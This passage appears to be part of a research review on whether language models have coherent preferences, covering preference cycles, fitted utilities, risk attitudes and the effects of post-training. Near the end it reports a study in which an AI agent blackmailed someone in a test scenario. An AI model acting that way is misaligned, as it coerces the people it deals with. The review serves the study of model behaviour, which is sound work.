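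When the model judged the texts as one of the more distinctive characters, the best predictor of its answers was how uncertain its forecasts were in that role compared with the Assistant role. G. interprets this as a likelihood-ratio test in which the model compares the current character with the Assistant. The evidence is indirect because the comparison used the spread of each forecast rather than the loss on the words that actually appeared.

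### Testing for a patchwork

Inconsistent behaviour alone doesn't show that an assistant is a mix of many speakers, because people are inconsistent too. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) cites work by William Fleeson in which stable differences between people typically accounted for 20 to 40% of the variation in how people expressed personality traits. The rest came from changes within each person. Models given a personality also vary with the setting. In *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026), agents with opposite personality prompts were easier to tell apart in friendly introductions than in negotiations.

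A better test is whether traits vary together across situations. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) writes behaviour as

$$Y=\tau+s(X)+\varepsilon,$$

where $\tau$ is the speaker's stable level of a trait, $s(X)$ is the response to situation $X$ and $\varepsilon$ is noise. To apply this to an assistant, researchers could make many versions of it with slightly different post-training and measure each version's honesty in two situations, such as giving medical advice and discussing its own mistakes. If both depend on the same $\tau$, the covariance between the two scores across versions is the variance of $\tau$. In a patchwork, each situation has its own $\tau$ from a different speaker, and if these vary independently the covariance is zero.

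Repeating the same conversations with a single version wouldn't work. If its persona is fixed, $\tau$ doesn't vary, and even a perfectly coherent assistant would show no covariance.

Existing results suggest something between a single unified character and a complete patchwork. Training on flawed code changed behaviour in unrelated conversations, which we would not expect from a complete patchwork. But in Minder and colleagues' experiment, the assistant's values and its refusals of harmful requests did not change together. Early comments improved its choices in dilemmas far more than late ones did, but late comments worked at least as well for refusals.

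The opinions of Bang and colleagues' simulated voters were more strongly correlated than real people's. An assistant whose traits are more strongly correlated than people's may be imitating a stereotype, so strong correlation would not be enough to show that its persona is realistic.

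## Whether a mixture of authors can act as one goal-directed agent

A speaker can keep the same tone and manners in every conversation without wanting the same things in each. A goal-directed agent also needs *coherence*, which means that its choices fit one stable ranking of outcomes. If it chooses A over B and B over C, it should choose A over C. When all its choices fit such a ranking, we can represent them by giving each outcome a number, its *utility*, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. A "preference" here is only a pattern in choices, so a language model can have one whether or not it feels anything.

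Coherence means having consistent preferences, which is different from being competent or staying on task. A chess beginner who always wants to win has coherent preferences but still loses most games. A model could lack coherent preferences but still stay on task, for example by working steadily on one program for days, putting speed before safety throughout, and then putting safety before speed in the next program.

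### Three authors and a cycle

Coherent authors can add up to an incoherent whole. Suppose that three equally common authors rank three outcomes differently:

- Author 1 prefers A to B and B to C.
- Author 2 prefers B to C and C to A.
- Author 3 prefers C to A and A to B.

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. This is Condorcet's paradox, a classic problem in voting theory. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) traces it to the thirteenth century, when Ramon Llull wrote about church elections.

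A model that draws an author afresh for each choice sides with the majority two thirds of the time. Its three choices form a cycle if they all follow the majority or all go against it, which happens with probability

$$\left(\tfrac23\right)^3+\left(\tfrac13\right)^3=\tfrac13.$$

Choosing by coin toss would form a cycle only a quarter of the time, so this blend of coherent authors is less coherent than a model with no preferences. A model that always gives the most likely answer is even less coherent, because it always follows the majority and so its choices always form a cycle.

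An ideal predictor that makes all three choices in one text never cycles, because each choice rules out the authors who would have chosen differently. If it chooses A over B, only authors 1 and 3 remain possible. If it then chooses B over C, only author 1 remains, so it will choose A over C. Its choices still vary between texts, because different texts follow different authors.

Averaging the authors' utilities gives a third result. Suppose author 1 feels strongly and gives A, B and C utilities of 4, 2 and 0, while the other two give their first, second and third choices 2, 1 and 0. The totals are 5 for A, 4 for B and 3 for C, so the blend has a single ranking and is coherent. (If all three felt equally strongly, the totals would tie and the blend would be indifferent.)

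A network could in principle average the authors' predictions either before or after the softmax. If its score for each option is that option's utility, averaging the authors' scores before the softmax averages their utilities. The mixture prediction averages their probabilities after the softmax, so it keeps the cycle. The table shows how often three choices form a cycle in each case. Its last row uses the unequal utilities.

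| How the model combines the authors | All three choices in one text | Each choice in a separate text |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal predictor, sampled | 0% | 33% |
| One shared forecast, sampled | 33% | 33% |
| One shared forecast, likeliest answer only | 100% | 100% |
| Averaged utilities, higher one only | 0% | 0% |

Researchers usually ask each question in a separate conversation, so an ideal predictor has no earlier answer to stay consistent with. Its choices then form a cycle as often as those of a model that can't tell the authors apart, which means this setup can't detect capacity blending. Asking all three questions in one conversation could reveal it.

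### Characters with goals

In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus argued that language models are best understood as simulators. On this view, a model can write characters who pursue goals but has no goals of its own. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) describe a related position, that a model is a superposition of billions of possible characters with no stable identity underneath. If so, a model should have as many preference rankings as characters, and the prompt should determine which ranking appears.

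In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had a model choose between outcomes while speaking as various American politicians, then compared the utilities implied by its choices. The correlation was 0.98 between the utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 between those for Sanders and Donald Trump. The same weights can therefore produce weakly correlated rankings, depending on whom the model is speaking as.

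The persona selection model adds that post-training makes one character, the Assistant, far more likely than the rest. The Assistant's choices could then be coherent even if the underlying model has no preference ranking of its own.

One reply to the argument from cycles is that authors share many preferences. Nearly everybody would prefer \$500,000 to \$10, and a fall in poverty to an asteroid strike. The three authors above disagree as much as three people can. Suppose instead that the majority's choices fit one ranking and that a share $p$ of authors sides with the majority on every pair. If the model draws an author afresh for each choice, three choices form a cycle with probability $p(1-p)$, which is 9% if 90% of authors agree and about 1% if 99% do. A model with no ranking of its own could therefore look coherent on questions on which nearly everyone agrees.

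### Consistency and scale

The best-known evidence for coherent preferences is the main experiment by Mazeika and colleagues. They gave 23 chat models pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or a rise in interest rates, and asked which the model would prefer. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked ten times, at a temperature of 1. Then they fitted a utility to each outcome that varies around an average $\mu$ with a variance $\sigma^2$, so that the probability of choosing $x$ over $y$ is

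$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The fitted utilities better predicted the choices of more capable models, and those choices also formed fewer cycles. For the largest models, the probability that three choices formed a cycle was below 1%. Random choices would form a cycle a quarter of the time, so at most about one triple in 25 could have been random. On open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

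These results rule out a model that makes most of its choices by sampling from authors who sharply disagree. They don't establish that the model has its own ranking, since shared human preferences or a dominant Assistant character would also make cycles rare.

Narrowing could also make a model look coherent. Suppose 60% of authors take the majority side on every pair of options, and the majority's choices fit one ranking. If a new author is drawn for each comparison, the choices among three options form a cycle 24% of the time. A model that post-training has taught to give only the majority's answer never produces a cycle, so it would look perfectly coherent even though 40% of authors disagree with each of its choices.

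Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models' utilities were more similar to one another, and suggested overlapping pretraining data as the reason. That explanation would support the reply that authors share preferences. But developers also post-train their assistants in similar ways, and comparing the models' utilities can't show how much of the similarity comes from each cause.

In another experiment, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly. For each question, they drew a new set of six simulated citizens, with profiles based on American census data, and trained the model to reproduce how the vote split. The model's agreement with the majority vote rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The training targets therefore came from a different draw of authors for each question. Counting cycles in the model's preferences before and after this training would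 show whether learning from a mixed population makes a model less coherent.

### Improving one option step by step

A utility function that fits a fixed set of choices may not extend to new ones. Ajayi and colleagues tested this by taking outcomes from the same collection and writing three worse and three better versions of each. A model that chooses an outcome over an alternative should also choose a better version of that outcome over the alternative. Otherwise its preferences form a cycle, because it prefers the better version to the original, the original to the alternative, and the alternative to the better version.

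They compared the seven versions of 100 outcomes with 30 fixed alternatives, 20 times each. A model passed a case if its rate of choosing the outcome never fell as the outcome improved. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.6% with it. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better, at 54.1% and 74.3%, so consistency did not always rise with size. The smallest model, GPT-5.4 Nano, passed in 25.3% of cases without reasoning and 58.2% with it.

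A model fails the test if even one of the seven values dips slightly, but it passes if it rejects all seven versions every time.

A mixture of coherent authors would pass this test completely. If improving an outcome never makes any author less likely to choose it, it won't make the mixture less likely to choose it either. The failures therefore don't show that these models blend authors with different values. They could come from noise, misread options, or wording changes that lead the model to infer a different author at each step.

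### Several rankings in one model

Chawla and colleagues tested directly whether inconsistent choices come from a mixture of consistent rankings. They had seven open models compare pairs of items from four sets of 50, choosing the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the American city with more people, or the isotope with the longer half-life. They varied the wording, the order of the two options and their labels.

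They first checked whether one ranking plus random noise could explain the choices. If it could, then whenever A beats B and B beats C at least half the time each, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the three-author example, A beats B and B beats C 2/3 of the time each, but A beats C only 1/3 of the time. The models' choices broke this rule far more often than noise would predict, even with the wording and order held fixed. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

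That example is a true cycle, which no single ranking can produce. The general test is less decisive because it assumes equal noise for every item. With unequal noise, a single ranking can break the rule. If A is slightly better than B on average but A's value fluctuates widely, A may beat C only a little more than half the time, even though B almost always beats C. Mazeika and colleagues' formula allows for this by giving each outcome its own variance.

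Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of rankings, which draws a ranking for each choice and then an answer based on that ranking. The mixture often predicted choices left out of the fit better than a single ranking did. The table gives the effective number of rankings, which is 3 when three rankings are equally common and close to 1 when one dominates. Asterisks mark fits that did not converge properly.

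| Respondent | Whom to sacrifice | Jokes | City populations | Half-lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 1.64* | 2.99 | 4.08 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 2.00 | 2.18 | 1.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 3.49* | 4.86 | 1.00 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 1.88 | 3.03 | 4.48 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 2.97* |
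| Humans | 2.57 | | | |

They suggest that the rankings reflect the many authors and annotators behind a model, and call this a "parliament of thoughts". The two factual sets count against a simple version of that idea, because differences in values could explain different rankings of whom to save, but not of which city is larger. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings for cities and only one for half-lives. Some of these rankings probably describe different ways of guessing. The highest counts are the least certain, because on artificial data the method recovered up to four rankings well but did worse with five.

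Post-training evidently doesn't always leave a model with a single ranking, since all seven models had been through it. Gemma 4 31B had one ranking for moral dilemmas and about three for jokes, so the same model can look like one agent on one subject and several on another.

### Risk preferences in the output scores

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, studied how twelve post-trained models trade off risk and return. Each model had to choose, with a single letter, between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation. Buchanan and Foster read the preferences of the seven open models directly from the output scores (logits), and mostly used repeated answers for the five closed models.

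They described each model's preferences by a utility

$$V=\mu-\beta(\sigma^2+\mu^2),$$

where $\mu$ is the expected return in percent, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, and a larger $\beta$ means more aversion to risk. Every model was risk averse, with $\beta$ ranging from about 0.003 for two Qwen models to 0.011 for Ministral 3. Offered a 10% return with a standard deviation of 30%, or a 14% return with one of 40%, an investor takes the riskier portfolio if $\beta$ is below about 0.005. The fitted Qwen models would take it and Ministral would not.

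Between 86% and 100% of each model's scored triples were free of cycles, and for ten of the twelve models the figure was above 96%. These percentages are based on the answer each model found more probable, and its sampled answers can be less consistent. If one portfolio is better by one unit of $V$, the fitted formula predicts that Gemma 4 31B will choose it 81% of the time and Llama 3.1 8B only 51%. For three portfolios one unit apart, Llama's sampled choices would form a cycle about a quarter of the time, although its more probable answers were consistent in 99% of triples.

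A mixture of investors would also pass this test if they differed only in $\beta$. For any two portfolios, investors on one side of a threshold value of $\beta$ prefer the first and those on the other side prefer the second. The majority therefore always agrees with the investor with the median $\beta$, whose choices are coherent. Condorcet's paradox arises only when people differ in more than one way, so a portfolio task with a single trade-off is a poor test for it.

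The models were less consistent about features that shouldn't matter. When both portfolios were identical, most models strongly favoured one position, usually the first. Mazeika and colleagues interpreted similar behaviour as a way of expressing indifference in a forced choice, since averaging over both orders gives an even split. But adding a third portfolio that was worse than both also changed how strongly models preferred one of the original two. On a scale where 1 means no change, scores ranged from 0.12 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.92 for Llama 3.1 8B.

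Buchanan and Foster also trained Llama 3.1 8B to adopt chosen values of $\beta$, and its choices matched the targets closely. Later training can therefore give a model a coherent attitude to risk, whatever mixture of authors it started with.

### Preferences as incentives

An agent acts on its preferences as well as reporting them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested whether seven post-trained models would work harder for outcomes they ranked highly. Zhou and Ackerman fitted utilities to each model's choices in four areas, including which country's people to save and which policies to adopt. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit.

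Each model then wrote essays, translations, grant abstracts and technical incident reports. The prompt described a competition and named an outcome that a sponsor would fund if the model's entry won. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in another it came from the bottom third. Three language models judged pairs of entries without knowing which outcome went with each entry.

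| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against no such request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The 95% interval for the high-ranked outcomes runs from 48.7% to 53.6%, so any benefit was small at most. Asking the models for more effort led to better work, so they had room to improve.

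This counts against the idea that the fitted utilities act as general goals. Outcomes still had some influence, since harmful ones made the work worse. But Zhou and Ackerman chose those outcomes because developers had probably trained the models to avoid them, so post-training may have created that response. They also cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their refusals and their advice about donations, but had mixed or no effects on task performance.

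The pattern makes sense for a model that predicts what a certain kind of author would write. Calling the writer world-class changes which author the model predicts, and asking for effort describes a better text. The cause a sponsor will fund is little evidence of how well the entry is written. But a conscientious human professional might also write equally well for either cause, and the experiment had no human comparison. A model's failure to respond to a prize is therefore weak evidence that it has no goals.

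### Errors that vary from one attempt to the next

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached coherence through mistakes. They asked whether a capable AI would fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving unpredictably. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into two parts,

$$\text{error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ between attempts. A model that always gives the same wrong answer has bias but no variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence".

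They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science, general knowledge, programming and safety questions, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. The share of error due to variance rose with the length of the model's reasoning. Harder questions take longer, which might explain the rise, but the share was also higher in longer attempts than in shorter attempts at the same question, even though the two groups were about equally accurate.

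In larger Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the error on easy questions and a somewhat larger share on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, small transformers learned to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Their bias fell faster than their variance as they got larger. Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

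The arithmetic of the measure makes this hard to conclude. Their programming score records whether the model's code passes each of a set of tests. If it passes a test with probability $p$, the squared error is $1-p$ and the variance is $p(1-p)$, so the share due to variance is exactly $p$. A model that passes every test 90% of the time scores 0.9, and one that passes every test 10% of the time scores 0.1. Improvement can therefore raise the score even if nothing about the model's goals has changed. (This doesn't explain the result for long reasoning, where accuracy was lower or about the same.)

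*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, makes a more general version of this objection. A model with tiny errors that are mostly variance would count as very incoherent, while a rock, which does the same thing every time, would count as perfectly coherent. The post also argues that the small transformers' bias came from a lack of ability, so it is not evidence about wrong goals. It adds that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones.

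One of the researchers behind *The Hot Mess of AI* replied that "coherence" had been a confusing name. A more precise name would be consistency of errors across samples, which differs from making few errors and from making consistent errors within one transcript. For example, an ideal system that predicts the three authors makes perfectly consistent choices within each text but different ones between texts. If one author's ranking were the correct one, much of the system's error would be variance, even though each text was the work of a coherent agent.

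A commenter on the post argued that such a system, which picks a goal at random and then pursues it, would be unstable. If it had no memory of yesterday's work, it might pick a different goal today and achieve little. How unstable it would be depends on how much of its own past text it can read. If a model keeps notes on its earlier work, those notes are evidence of which author it has been, and an ideal predictor would continue as that author.

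Variance in answers is neither necessary nor sufficient for incoherent goals. For example, a model that always chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A has no variance in its answers, but no ranking fits its choices.

### Before and after post-training

All the preference results so far come from post-trained models, so they can't show whether coherence comes from predicting text or from later training. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a comparison. It uses the 500-outcome method to measure *decisiveness*, the average of $|2P-1|$ over all pairs of outcomes, where $P$ is the fitted probability of choosing one outcome over the other. Decisiveness is 0% for a model that is indifferent between all outcomes and 100% for one that always makes the same choice for any given pair.

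Decisiveness was 84.8% for Llama 3.3 70B, equivalent to choosing the preferred outcome 92% of the time on every pair. Two versions of OLMo 3 32B, which developers had post-trained differently from the same starting point, differed widely. The Instruct version scored 61.3% and the Think version 33.2%, equivalent to choosing the preferred outcome 81% and 67% of the time. (The Think version also gave odd answers on another test, possibly because of its chat format, so part of the difference may not concern preferences.)

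The results for Qwen3 14B support the same conclusion. The released assistant scored 65.3%, while an assistant that Nutter and colleagues trained from the base version scored about 18%. They trained theirs on a little more web text, then on 200,000 examples of instructions, science and programming. Their training differed from the developer's in several ways and may have produced a generally weaker model, but the gap suggests that firm preferences in released assistants depend heavily on how developers post-train them.

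Firm preferences are also easy to damage. When Nutter and colleagues trained the finished Qwen assistant on invented documents designed to give it a quirk, its decisiveness fell to 33.4% on average over four quirks. When they trained the base model on the same documents and added the resulting weight changes to the assistant, its decisiveness fell only to 44.5%. On OLMo's Instruct version, weight changes learned before post-training did not lower decisiveness, while those learned at later stages lowered it by 17 to 29 points. Nutter and colleagues suggest that directly training the assistant interferes with the post-training that made it coherent.

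Decisiveness is not quite the same as coherence, because an agent can have a perfectly stable ranking and still care little about most outcomes. But blending can lower decisiveness. If the formula were fitted to the three authors' choices, it would give A, B and C the same utility, and decisiveness would be zero.

There is some evidence of goal-directed behaviour before post-training. Nutter and colleagues report results by Cho and colleagues, who tested whether a model with 120 billion parameters, acting as an AI agent, would blackmail someone when given the opportunity. Before instruction training, the ordinary version did so 19% of the time, and a version trained on documents about good values did so 0% of the time. In Nutter and colleagues' own tests, the ordinary version's rate was 37% after instruction training and 45% after reinforcement learning. The two groups ran their tests separately,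 so the increase from 19% is uncertain. Still, the 19% rate shows that a model can write an agent that takes harmful steps toward a goal without being trained as an assistant, as the simulator view would predict.

That result covers one character in one kind of story, so it doesn't show whether the same goal would appear in the model's other texts. The coin experiment by Marks and colleagues is more relevant, because the outcome there did not depend on any character's choice, and only the post-trained model favoured the outcome that led to a pleasant task.

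The evidence therefore shows that base models can write goal-directed characters, but not that they have a ranking of outcomes that persists from one character to the next. The evidence that rankings are stable, and that they fail to act as incentives, comes from assistants. Researchers could settle much of this by giving a base model three contested choices, sometimes all in one text and sometimes in separate texts, and sampling at a temperature of 1. If the choices often formed cycles across separate texts but rarely within one text, that would suggest a mixture that commits to one author at a time. Frequent cycles in both cases would suggest capacity blending or noise. Few cycles in either would suggest preferences that most authors share or that belong to the model itself.
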